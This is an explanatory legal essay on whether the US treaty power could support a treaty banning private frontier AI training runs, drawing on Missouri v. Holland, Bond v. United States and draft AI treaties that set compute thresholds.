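# Whether Frontier AI Development Is a Proper Subject of the US Treaty Power

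## The treaty power and four possible AI treaties

The treaty power is the President's power, under Article II of the Constitution, to make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Constitution does not list the subjects that treaties may cover. This causes no difficulty for most treaties, which deal with accepted subjects such as peace, trade, borders and extradition. A treaty that required the United States to stop its own companies from building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would be a harder case. It would govern what private firms do with their own computers within the United States, and a critic could call it domestic regulation in the form of a treaty. Researchers have been proposing treaties of roughly this kind since 2023, but none is in force and no court has considered one. Any view on whether the treaty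 power reaches that far is therefore an inference from tests that judges and scholars developed for other treaties.

### The constitutional clauses

The Treaty Clause gives the President power, "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate, to make Treaties," as long as two-thirds of the senators present concur (National Archives transcription, *The Constitution of the United States*). The House of Representatives has no role. The two-thirds rule owes much to a dispute over Spain, according to the law professor Michael Ramsey in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause* (2025). In the mid-1780s, Spain offered good trading terms if the United States would give up its demands on the Mississippi. The northern states wanted the trade and had most of the votes in Congress. But the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, required the assent of nine of the thirteen states,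 and the southern states blocked the deal. The framers of the 1787 Constitution kept a supermajority so that one region could not bargain away another's interests. They also saw that a bad treaty would be harder to undo than a bad statute, which Congress can repeal, because a treaty is a promise to another country.

The Constitution sets a demanding procedure for making treaties but doesn't state what subjects they may cover. Congress can pass a law with a simple majority of each house, but the law must rest on a power that the Constitution grants. Most of these powers, known as the enumerated powers, are listed in Article I, section 8. They include taxing, regulating commerce with foreign nations and among the states, coining money, granting patents and raising armies. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people every power that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal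 government nor denies to the states, which is why ordinary crime and most property law are state matters.

The last item in the list, the Necessary and Proper Clause, lets Congress pass laws to carry out its own listed powers and also "all other Powers vested by this Constitution in the Government," which include the treaty power. This raises the question of whether the President and the Senate can make a treaty on a subject that Congress could not otherwise legislate on, and whether Congress can then pass the law that carries it out. Opponents of the 1794 Jay Treaty with Britain, which dealt with property ownership among other things, thought that this would leave the federal government without limits. Alexander Hamilton replied that the treaty power was not restricted to subjects on which Congress could otherwise legislate. The Supreme Court sided with Hamilton in *Missouri v. Holland*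 (1920). In *Bond v. United States* (2014), three justices proposed a subject-matter limit, a rule that some topics cannot be the subject of a US treaty, whatever procedure the President and Senate follow.

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land," and judges in every state must follow them over state law. If Texas passed a statute licensing large AI projects and a valid treaty with domestic force prohibited them, the treaty would override the statute.

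Many treaties do not have domestic force. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, distinguishes between treaties that are self-executing and those that are not. A self-executing treaty becomes federal law as soon as the United States ratifies it. A treaty that is not self-executing binds the country under international law, but American courts cannot enforce its obligations until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. The distinction goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), and the Supreme Court applied it in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). To decide which kind a treaty is, courts look at its wording and any conditions the Senate attached to its consent.

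A ban on private AI development would almost certainly need a statute. Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot spend federal money by itself and have suggested that it cannot create criminal liability either, since the Constitution leaves both to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point. A ban would have little effect without penalties or paid inspectors. The proposals also tend to have each country promise to prohibit something, which looks like a commitment to legislate later. If the Senate consented to such a treaty but Congress passed no statute, American companies could lawfully continue development and the United States would be in breach.

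### Treaties and executive agreements

Most US international agreements never go through this process. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments* (2026), a draft chapter from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of US law, repeats a State Department count of 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements from 1939 to 1989. An executive agreement is one that the President makes without the two-thirds vote, on the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the President's own constitutional powers. The North American Free Trade Agreement was one, approved by ordinary majorities in both houses. International law treats the two forms alike, and no court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. An AI agreement could therefore be an executive agreement backed by a statute. The scope of the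 treaty power would then hardly come up, because the agreement's validity would depend on the powers of Congress and the President. The question here concerns agreements that do go to the Senate for the two-thirds vote. That is a realistic possibility, since the United States still uses Article II treaties for arms control, as Ramsey's Heritage Foundation essay points out.

### Training runs, and why proposals regulate compute

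A modern AI system is a neural network, which is in effect a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A computer sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly against a large body of data until the system performs well, and this computation is called a training run. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly, as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters. The definition covers both the initial building of a new model (pre-training) and further training of an existing one (post-training).

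The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives figures of about 2×10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2×10^25 for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase.

"Compute," short for computing power, is a proxy for what regulators care about, a system's capabilities. Scher and colleagues would rather cap capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, and after training a dangerous system may already exist. A developer does know roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it. Compute is also physical, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Belfield estimated in 2024 that regulators could concentrate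 on five to ten companies worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain had only one to three suppliers, while the goods covered by nuclear export controls had between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

Compute becomes a weaker stand-in for capability as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. On that trend, after four years a run at a fixed cap would reach a level of capability that had once taken about eighty times as much compute. To keep the limit on capability from loosening, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap, restrict research into better methods, or do both. Either way, the treaty would come to cover smaller and more local activity, where doubts about the treaty power are strongest.

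### What the drafts would require of a state

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 text is the most detailed model available, though they describe its numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote. It has a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China, and it sorts training runs by size:

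| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 FLOP and the applicable ban | Allowed with advance reporting, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |

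These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. The agreement's technical body could change the thresholds, subject to a veto by either the United States or China, and could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

For the treaty power, the wording of the obligation matters more than the numerical limits. In Article IV, each party promises to conduct no training runs above the limits itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The first promise, which covers a government's own laboratories, resembles any arms-control undertaking, while the second commits the government to regulating private people at home.

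Other articles go further into the domestic economy. Owners could keep their chips, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the coalition, under continuous verification. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, which limits how much training an undeclared cluster could do. Each state would also prohibit certain research, including work on much more efficient training methods and on better AI chips, and would set up an agency to penalize people who did it, amending its statutes where necessary. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the research ban but include it because of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

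A related draft treaty accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would lead to human extinction. Article I, published on the book's website, addresses the development of superintelligence and requires parties to "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions." Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, parties must also refuse to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it, which makes the ban considerably broader than one on superintelligence itself. The article also gives countries a reason to join, since only parties may own or operate, without supervision, the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence.

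The full version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, has the same three FLOP figures but different institutions. A new international agency with a fifteen-member council would run the system. A mid-sized run reported to the agency could go ahead after 30 days without a response, unless the agency had asked for more time. Scher and colleagues would instead require written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, so a Chinese official could stop a project of lawful size in an American data center. The website's drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Both drafts are useful as worked examples of an obligation but are poor evidence of what governments would sign.

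The idea of giving one body the exclusive right to build frontier AI is older than either draft. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure international facility as the only lawful developer of advanced AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), with some reservations about the term, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. States would create the consortium by treaty, ban everyone else's large training runs, and require cloud-computing companies to block them. Members would share the benefits. The paper suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that Scher and colleagues reached two years later. That was already about one-twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and the paper's description of the technology is now out of date. The paper also sets aside the legislation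 that a ban would need, and therefore the constitutional problem.

### Designs A to D

Four imagined treaties, simplified from these proposals, make it possible to try each legal test on the same facts.

Design A is a reciprocal ban. The United States, China and other states each prohibit private training runs above a compute threshold on their own soil, and each accepts inspection. Examples that need a number use 10^24 FLOP. A real treaty would also cover government laboratories, because the ban would achieve little without them. Design A leaves them out because a government's promise about its own laboratories raises no serious doubt about the treaty power, whereas a ban on private training does.

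Design B, the consortium monopoly, is Design A plus a multinational body with the exclusive right to do frontier training. An American company would lose that line of business to an institution that several governments control.

Design C, the wide ban, extends Design A to small training runs and to research that could lead to frontier systems. Its limits on research go about as far as those proposed by Scher and colleagues, but its limits on training go further, since their draft does not restrict runs under 10^22 FLOP. Design C could cover a graduate student testing a more efficient training method on a few chips.

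In Design D, the United States agrees to ban private training in a treaty with a nominal partner, a state that has no stake in AI development and gives nothing in return. Nobody has proposed such a treaty, but it is useful as a control. An American company would face the same prohibition under Design D as under Design A, so a test that upholds A and strikes down D must depend on the dealings between the two governments. A test that treats them alike depends only on domestic conduct or only on procedure.

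### Three separate questions

A company could make three separate arguments against one of these treaties in court. It could argue that AI training is not something a US treaty may address. It could argue that Congress lacks the power to pass the implementing statute, even if the treaty itself is valid. Or it could argue that the ban violates individual rights, for instance because restrictions on publishing research abridge free speech or because idling a data center takes private property without compensation.

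This section is about whether a treaty may address frontier AI development at all, and it covers Congress's power only where that bears on the question. Under *Missouri v. Holland*, a valid treaty gives Congress the power to implement it, so the scope of the treaty power can determine how far the implementing statute may reach. If Congress could ban large training runs under its commerce power without a treaty, the limits of the treaty power matter less.

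This discussion leaves out individual rights, though they are important. Mulligan notes that every international agreement is subject to the Constitution's constraints, a point four justices made forcefully in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), and the research ban in particular would be vulnerable to challenge. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that the constitutionality of the closest American precedent, the rule that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, has never been settled. But a company could raise the same objections to an ordinary act of Congress with no treaty involved.

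## Missouri v. Holland and the broad view of the treaty power

On the broad view, the United States may make a treaty on any subject on which it genuinely agrees with another state, as long as the treaty violates no express prohibition in the Constitution. The main authority for this view is *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 Supreme Court case about whether Missouri or the federal government could regulate the hunting of migratory birds.

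### From the 1913 bird law to the Supreme Court

States regulated hunting until March 1913, when Congress put migratory birds under federal protection. The new law covered geese, ducks, snipe and other birds that "do not remain permanently the entire year within the borders of any State" (quoted in *Carey v. South Dakota*, 1919). Federal trial courts in Arkansas and Kansas soon held the law unconstitutional. They reasoned that each state owned the wild game within its borders on behalf of its people, and that Congress had no power to displace that control.

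The government took the Arkansas case to the Supreme Court, which heard argument and then ordered the parties to argue it again. They never did. According to the encyclopedia entry *Missouri v. Holland*, the government feared the outcome enough to delay the case. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, and others suggested a treaty, and the Wilson administration took up the idea. (This history invites the charge that the treaty was itself a pretext.)

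Great Britain, which still handled Canada's foreign relations, signed the treaty in August 1916. According to its preamble, many species crossed parts of both countries every year, were valuable as food and as eaters of harmful insects, and were in danger of extermination. The two countries agreed on closed seasons, with no hunting of migratory game birds between March 10 and September 1. Each also promised to take the measures needed to carry out the treaty or propose them to its legislature. In 1918 Congress passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which prohibited killing, capturing or selling the listed birds except as the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations allowed.

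Those regulations ended the duck season on December 31, while Missouri law allowed hunting from September 15 to April 30. When the federal game warden, Ray Holland, began arresting hunters, Missouri sued to stop him. The trial judge ruled for Holland, holding that the 1918 Act would have been unconstitutional without the treaty but was valid because of it.

Missouri appealed. According to the summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports* (1920), its lawyers accepted that the treaty power covered "those matters ordinarily the subject of treaties between sovereign powers," but argued that it did not extend to the powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. Otherwise, they said, the President and the Senate could take over state laws on quarantine, health and internal trade, decide when states held elections, force the sale of opium on them, or give part of a state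 to a foreign country. On April 19, 1920, the Court ruled against Missouri by seven votes to two. Justices Willis Van Devanter and Mahlon Pitney dissented without giving reasons.

### Holmes's argument

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's five-page majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Missouri v. Holland* began with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves only the powers that the Constitution does not delegate. Article II expressly delegates the power to make treaties, and Article VI makes treaties supreme law. Missouri therefore could not rely on the amendment alone and needed a reason for an exception. In a single sentence, Holmes added that if the treaty was valid, there could be "no dispute" about the statute, because the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress carry out federal powers.

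Missouri argued that a treaty cannot do what Congress could not do alone. Holmes first answered from the wording of Article VI. Acts of Congress are supreme law when made "in pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties are supreme when made "under the authority of the United States." He wrote that it was "open to question" whether that authority meant more than the formal steps for making a treaty. Taken alone, the remark suggests that a President and two-thirds of the senators present can agree to anything.

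Missouri argued that the framers chose this wording to keep in force the treaties the country had made under the Articles of Confederation, which could not have been made in pursuance of a Constitution that did not yet exist. Holmes did not respond to this argument. He did say that he wasn't implying that the treaty power had no qualifications, only that they "must be ascertained in a different way." He never explained what that way was, and much of the later debate is about what it should be.

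Holmes next argued from need, suggesting that Congress might be unable to address some problems of the "sharpest exigency" by statute without a treaty first. Article I forbids the states to make treaties, so if the federal government lacked the power too, no American government would have it. Holmes would not lightly assume such a gap. He added that the framers had created "an organism" whose growth they could not foresee, and that it had cost their successors "much sweat and blood" to prove that they had created a nation. Judges, he wrote, had to consider what the country had become when they decided what the Tenth Amendment reserved.

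Supporters of the broad view rely most on the next passage. Holmes wrote that the treaty did not contravene any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, so the only question was whether "some invisible radiation from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment" forbade it. Holmes was mocking Missouri's argument, which asked the Court to infer a specific ban from a general reservation of powers. He thought that a limit on an express power needed a firmer basis.

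Justice Holmes quickly dismissed Missouri's claim that it owned the birds, since they had not been in the state the day before and might be a thousand miles away in a week. Missouri's authority over hunting in the absence of a treaty did not help its case either, because treaties had been overriding state law since the 1790s on confiscated debts, foreigners' inheritance of land, and time limits for lawsuits.

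Holmes turned to what was special about this treaty only in his last paragraph. He wrote that it involved "a national interest of very nearly the first magnitude," which the country could protect only by acting with another country. The birds were "only transitorily" in Missouri, and without the treaty and the statute there might soon be none left to regulate. He thought it useless to rely on the states.

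### Two readings of the decision

How much *Missouri v. Holland* could help a company depends on the purpose of that last paragraph. On the broad reading, the paragraph explains why this treaty was worth making, and the Court had already finished its constitutional analysis. The treaty broke no express prohibition and the Tenth Amendment added none, so the treaty was valid. It would follow that treaties can address any subject. *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution* (2015), an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, defends the similar position that the treaty power has no subject-matter limits, though constraints that apply to every kind of federal power also apply to treaties.

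On the narrow reading, the last paragraph of the opinion is part of the reason for the result. The Court upheld a treaty about birds that two countries shared and neither could protect alone, so the narrow reading does not extend the holding to treaties on purely domestic subjects.

The government's brief in *Missouri v. Holland* supports the narrow reading. Justice Clarence Thomas drew attention to it in a footnote to his concurrence in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the chemical weapons case. In the brief, Solicitor General Alexander King described the treaty power as covering matters in which a foreign government "may have an interest" and which are proper subjects of negotiation with it. He expressly left open whether a treaty could protect "game which remains permanently within the United States." He did not need to answer that question because the treaty at issue covered only birds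 that regularly migrated between the United States and Canada.

King's reservation about resident game is good evidence of what the parties disputed, though it isn't a ruling and he didn't say that a treaty on resident game would be invalid. Even the side arguing for the widest power didn't ask the Court to hold that a treaty may cover any subject. Holmes described the question as the "general one" of whether the treaty and the statute interfered with rights reserved to the states. Strictly, then, the Court rejected a limit that protects the states' share of power, and upheld a treaty that would have passed almost any test of international subject matter.

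Holmes's wording gives the broad reading some support. He could have adopted King's formula about proper subjects of negotiation, which the Court had used in *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), but he wrote instead about "prohibitory words" and cited *Geofroy* only for the point that treaties can override state property law. If the absence of prohibitory words were the whole test, a treaty on quail that never leave Missouri would be valid. But that test is hard to reconcile with his statement that there were other qualifications to be found.

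### The federalism attack and its answer

The best-known scholarly dispute over the case began with the law professor Curtis Bradley. *The treaty power and American federalism* (Bradley 1998) attacked what he called the nationalist view, which combines the holding that the Tenth Amendment does not limit treaties with the belief, common among scholars by the 1990s, that treaties may address any subject. Bradley argued that either part might be tolerable alone, but that together they give the federal government essentially complete power over the states, because it could make supreme law on any topic as long as another country agreed to a treaty on it. He considered such power incompatible with American federalism.

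Bradley also argued that the problem had become more serious. Early treaties mostly dealt with matters such as trade barriers, neutrality and diplomatic immunity. Since the Second World War, countries have used treaties to regulate matters that were once purely internal, above all human rights. He did not think limiting treaties by subject was necessarily feasible, and he proposed that they face the same federalism limits as acts of Congress, even if that meant overruling *Missouri v. Holland*. He said he was not defending federalism as such, only denying that treaties deserve a special exemption from it.

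David Golove, another law professor, answered him in *Treaty-Making and the Nation* (2000). Golove thinks that text, structure and original intent leave little room for serious debate. He argues that the Constitution delegates the treaty power to the federal government and denies it to the states, so the Tenth Amendment reserves none of it to them. He also argues that negotiators need to present a united front, because a country that can't make promises on some subjects has less to trade.

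Golove's main contribution is historical. He shows that Americans had been arguing over the question in *Missouri v. Holland* since 1777, although Missouri's defeat is often described as unexpected. He also explains why Holmes used such heated language in a case about birds. While the Court was hearing the case, the Senate was considering the Treaty of Versailles, which was widely expected to lead to international conventions on child labor. Two years earlier, in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Court had struck down a federal child labor law as beyond Congress's powers. Golove concludes that the justices knowingly left open a way around that decision. Three of the five justices in the *Hammer* majority joined Holmes in 1920, so it is hard to dismiss *Missouri v. Holland* as the work of judges who cared little for the states.

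Bradley's best reply is to question what kind of disputes Golove's history covers. In *The Treaty Power and American Federalism, Part II* (2000), he called Golove's narrative enlightening, though "not without its difficulties." One difficulty is that most of Golove's leading examples arose largely from how states treated foreigners. Around 1795 the fight was over treaties that let foreigners own land, and around 1907 it was over Japanese children in San Francisco's segregated schools. In the 1820s treaty provisions clashed with the laws of the slave states, largely because southern states were jailing free black sailors from foreign ships. Only the last example, the fear around 1950 that human rights treaties would end segregation, concerned how the United States treated its own people. Long practice with treaties about the treatment of foreigners doesn't prove that the power extends to a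 country's treatment of its own people. An AI treaty that stopped an American company from using its own computers would be closer to the latter.

Golove answers this too, with *Missouri v. Holland* itself. The 1918 Act regulated when Missourians could shoot ducks in Missouri and protected no foreigner's rights, yet the Court upheld it. The decision also survived the Bricker Amendment, a series of attempts in the 1950s to restrict the treaty power by amending the Constitution. Bradley thinks the case for leaving the precedent alone is weak, because both treaty-making and the reach of federal legislation have changed so much since 1920. The change in federal legislation supports both sides, though. If Congress can now do alone most of what it once needed a treaty for, overruling the case would be less disruptive, but keeping it would also threaten the states less.

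The argument about political safeguards is more evenly balanced. Defenders of the nationalist view point out that the states are well protected in the Senate, where a third of the members plus one can block a treaty. But the framers had state legislatures choose senators, and the Seventeenth Amendment ended that in 1913. Senators now answer to the state's voters and owe the state government nothing. Even so, a two-thirds vote is hard to win, and a treaty that shut down a valuable industry in California or Texas would have trouble getting one.

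### Why Golove can accept subject-matter limits

Golove defends *Missouri v. Holland* against Bradley, but Thomas quoted him in *Bond* in support of limiting the treaty power. Golove had written that "virtually every authority, including the Supreme Court," has recognized "general subject matter limitations on treaties." That statement is consistent with his defense of *Holland*, because the treaty power can be limited to certain subjects without being limited by the powers reserved to the states.

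A federalism limit depends on which American government would normally control the matter, while a subject-matter limit depends on whether countries have reason to make agreements about it. In the 1790s, inheritance was a matter for the states, so a federalism limit would have blocked a treaty that let British subjects inherit land in Virginia. A subject-matter limit would have allowed it, because countries have long bargained over how they treat each other's citizens. A treaty with Iceland that set the design of couplings on American freight trains would satisfy a federalism limit, because Congress can regulate interstate railroads. It would fail a subject-matter limit, because Iceland has no railways and no reason to care about the design.

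Golove can therefore argue that the treaty power is limited by the idea of a treaty, not by the states' reserved powers. This is also his best answer to Bradley's charge of unlimited power, since the federal government may override state law by treaty only on subjects that are fit for treaties. Bradley replies that this limit may not exclude anything. He notes that most commentators either reject it or think it insignificant, since nearly any subject that countries actually make treaties about can plausibly be called international. If that is right, Golove's limit would rule out the Icelandic treaty and little else.

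Golove accepts a subject-matter limit on the treaty power but rejects a federalism limit. Bradley wants a federalism limit and doubts that a subject-matter limit can work. A subject-matter limit would be more useful to an AI company challenging a treaty, because it would give the company an argument that doesn't depend on how far Congress's powers extend. A federalism limit would do little for the company if Congress could ban large training runs under the commerce power anyway.

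Golove and the law professor Martin Lederman, writing on Just Security in 2014, also defended Holmes's conclusion that if a treaty is valid, so is the statute implementing it. Justices Antonin Scalia and Thomas had rejected that conclusion in *Bond*. This dispute concerns Congress's power to implement treaties, and taking either side does not settle what a treaty may address.

### A ban on training runs under each reading

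The broad reading of the treaty power easily covers Design A, in which the United States, China and others each ban large private training runs at home. Each party would be promising something the others want, and, individual rights aside, no clause of the Constitution prohibits the federal government from regulating AI training.

Design C, which extends the ban to small runs and to research, passes this test just as easily. It doesn't matter whether China has any reason to care about a student's experiment on a few chips. Even on the narrow reading, the small scale of the conduct is no objection by itself, since the 1918 Act allowed a federal warden to arrest one man for shooting one duck. But if the test allows a treaty on coursework as readily as one on the largest data centers, Bradley's complaint about unlimited power starts to look fair.

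Designs A and C both fail on the narrow reading if it requires the regulated thing itself to cross a border. Ducks fly to Canada, but a training run stays in one building, on chips that someone owns. In this respect it resembles the resident game that King set aside. Holmes's answer to Missouri's ownership claim would not work against Texas, which could point to land, power lines and workers that are there all year.

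*Missouri v. Holland* probably does not require that a treaty's subject physically cross a border. Holmes listed the national interest and the need for concerted action before he mentioned the birds' movements, and the movements matter mostly because they explain that need. Closed seasons in Missouri would accomplish little if Canadians shot the same ducks on their nests. The trial judge had also treated the effect on both countries' interests as controlling. On this account, migration is one way two countries can depend on each other's conduct, and there may be others. *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, a law review article, proposes a similar test, which looks at how international a problem is rather than at the subject matter of the law that addresses it.

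Pollution is a helpful comparison because a factory stays where it is while its smoke crosses the border. As early as 1919, in *United States v. Rockefeller*, a federal district judge who upheld the same bird law remarked that treaties could doubtless protect air and water from pollution as well. If he was right, a stationary activity can be a proper subject for a treaty when its effects reach other countries. Whether the effects of frontier AI do so is a separate and largely factual question.

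If the treaty's supporters are right, a dangerous system would threaten every country, wherever someone built it. A ban by the United States or China alone would do little good while companies in the other country kept training. Neither government could protect its people alone, and that need for joint action was the central point of Holmes's last paragraph. If the main harms of frontier AI instead fall on the country that uses it, through fraud or lost jobs, for example, each country could protect itself by its own laws. Design A would then resemble a treaty in which the United States and Canada each promised to protect its own quail. The exchange would be genuine, but neither country's quail would depend on the other's promise. The broad and narrow readings disagree mainly about treaties of this kind.

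Holmes relied on a prediction that there "soon might be no birds," and he did not ask for proof of it. The worst dangers of AI are also predictions, though a critic might object that the decline of the birds was already visible in 1920. Nobody in the case seriously disputed Holmes's prediction, but an AI company would dispute predictions about the dangers of AI.

Design C is harder to defend on the narrow reading, because most of what it covers is further from any international danger. If the bird treaty had also banned work on better shotguns, the ban would have had some logic, since better guns kill more ducks. But developing guns affects birds in Canada much less directly than hunting does.

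The bird treaty gives C some support. Its list of "migratory" insect-eating birds included chickadees and titmice, most of which stay in one area all year, and the Court upheld the treaty without going through the list. The precedent is weak, however, because Missouri attacked the whole scheme at once, and Holmes said that it was therefore unnecessary to go into details. A hunter arrested for killing a titmouse might have raised more directly the question of whether the treaty power covers birds that don't migrate.

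Even a court willing to accept some overreach would want a reason for it. The reason for the research limits is that more efficient training methods would soon defeat a cap on large runs. The reason for banning small runs as such is much weaker, since most of them are ordinary projects that will never come near a frontier system.

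## Treaties as dealings between nations: Justice Thomas in Bond v. United States

*Missouri v. Holland* did not settle whether a treaty must concern a matter between countries. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Justice Clarence Thomas argued that it must. In his view, the President and the Senate may use a treaty to manage dealings with other nations, but not to govern purely domestic affairs. Two other justices joined most of that argument, and no majority of the Court has adopted or rejected it.

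### A poisoning case under an arms-control treaty

In 2006 Myrlinda Haynes announced that she was pregnant, and her closest friend, a Pennsylvania microbiologist named Carol Anne Bond, discovered that Bond's husband was the father. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Between November 2006 and June 2007 she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Both chemicals can kill in high doses, though nobody disputed that Bond only wanted to give Haynes a rash. They were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

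The local police took no action, so Haynes turned to postal inspectors, whose cameras caught Bond stealing an envelope and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and, more surprisingly, with possessing and using a chemical weapon.

The weapons charges came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997. Each member country must make it a crime for people within its jurisdiction to do what the Convention forbids governments to do. Congress did so in a 1998 statute that closely follows the treaty's wording. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, and it makes using one a crime unless the purpose is peaceful. Bond pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison.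 She argued that applying the statute to her intruded on a matter that the Constitution leaves to the states.

In the trial court the government had given up the argument that Congress could have passed the statute under its power over interstate commerce. That left the treaty power as the only possible basis for the weapons charges. All nine justices voted to reverse, for different reasons. According to the Supreme Court's *No. 12-158* (2014), the official docket, the opinions lined up like this:

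| Opinion | Joined by | Reason for reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts (for the Court) | Kennedy, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan | The statute does not cover a purely local assault |
| Scalia | Thomas; Alito for Part I only | The statute covers Bond's conduct, but Congress had no power to pass such a law |
| Thomas | Scalia; Alito for Parts I to III only | Treaties may not regulate purely domestic affairs |
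| Alito | Nobody | The Convention exceeds the treaty power so far as it requires a law against conduct like Bond's |

Alito joined Parts I to III of Thomas's opinion, which contain the history and the precedents. He did not join the opening, where Thomas endorses Scalia's view of Congress's power, or the closing paragraphs, where Thomas says he would draw a line "in an appropriate case." Alito preferred to ask whether a treaty's subject is of legitimate international concern. Three justices therefore accepted Thomas's historical case for a limit, but only two accepted the whole opinion, and lower courts don't have to follow any of it. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (Dodge 2014) counts three justices who would have recognized limits that courts could enforce.

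### What the test asks

Like Bradley, Thomas worried that an unlimited treaty power would give the federal government a police power, the general authority to regulate everyday life that the Constitution leaves to the states. He thought self-executing treaties were even more dangerous because they change domestic law without a House vote. That second worry hardly applies to a ban on AI training, which would almost certainly need a statute and therefore a House vote.

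Justice Thomas wrote in Bond that a treaty must "relate to intercourse with other nations," meaning dealings of any kind, including those with their people and property. He has since kept to a sharp division between foreign and domestic powers. According to Reason (2026), his dissent in the 2026 tariffs case placed the regulation of foreign commerce outside the core of legislative power, so that Congress could delegate it to the President without limit.

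Thomas's opinion supports two tests, one much stricter than the other. Under the lenient test, a treaty needs only some real connection to the country's dealings with another country. Thomas objected to treaties on "matters without any nexus to foreign relations," and left open how far a treaty related to those dealings could reach into local matters. Under the strict test, a treaty may change legal rights inside the United States only where foreigners or their property are involved. Thomas did not state this as a rule, but he described the early treaties that way and complained that modern ones regulate how governments treat their own citizens.

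Golove and Lederman (2014), in *Stepping back from the precipice in Bond*, read Justice Thomas's view strictly, as assuming that other nations have no legitimate interest in how the United States treats its own people at home. On that reading, a treaty banning American companies' training runs would be hard to defend. It would have a good chance on the lenient reading, so it matters a lot which one the historical evidence supports.

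### European books and founding-era dictionaries

Thomas began with three European jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Hugo Grotius, Samuel Pufendorf and Emer de Vattel. Together they mention treaties on peace, alliances, captives, import duties, rights of passage and fortresses. He concluded from this that treaties governed "genuinely international matters such as war, peace, and trade."

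The lists are accurate, but they only give examples. Vattel's ends in "etc.," and he thought there were as many classes of treaty as there were kinds of relations between nations. Pufendorf's *On treaties*, a chapter in a different work from the one Thomas cited, sorts treaties by whether they restate a duty that natural law already imposes or go beyond it, rather than by topic. Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, a Swiss jurist whom Thomas did not cite, wrote in *Of public treaties in general* that equal treaties might relate to commerce, to alliance in war, "or in short to any other matters." He did define public treaties as agreements about things that "directly concern the welfare of the state." That would exclude a king's private business, but many domestic questions concern the welfare of the state. These books are good evidence of what treaties usually did, but weak evidence that a treaty on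 another subject would have been void.

The dictionaries add little to Thomas's argument, because a definition that illustrates a word by its common uses doesn't exclude the uncommon ones. Several define a treaty by naming its usual subjects. James Buchanan's, from 1769, calls it an agreement between nations "for peace, commerce, navigation, &c." Thomas conceded that Samuel Johnson's, the most famous of them, called a treaty a "compact of accommodation relating to public affairs," without naming any subjects. Thomas's other examples include a commercial dictionary, which could be expected to dwell on commerce, and Noah Webster's of 1828, published forty years after ratification.

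### Treaties under the Articles of Confederation

Thomas's evidence from practice is better, and it is his main support for the strict version. Before the Constitution, Congress made treaties on borders, peace, fishing rights, loans from France, consuls and the treatment of ships. He wrote that whenever these treaties affected legal rights on American territory, they dealt only with rights relating to foreign subjects or foreign property.

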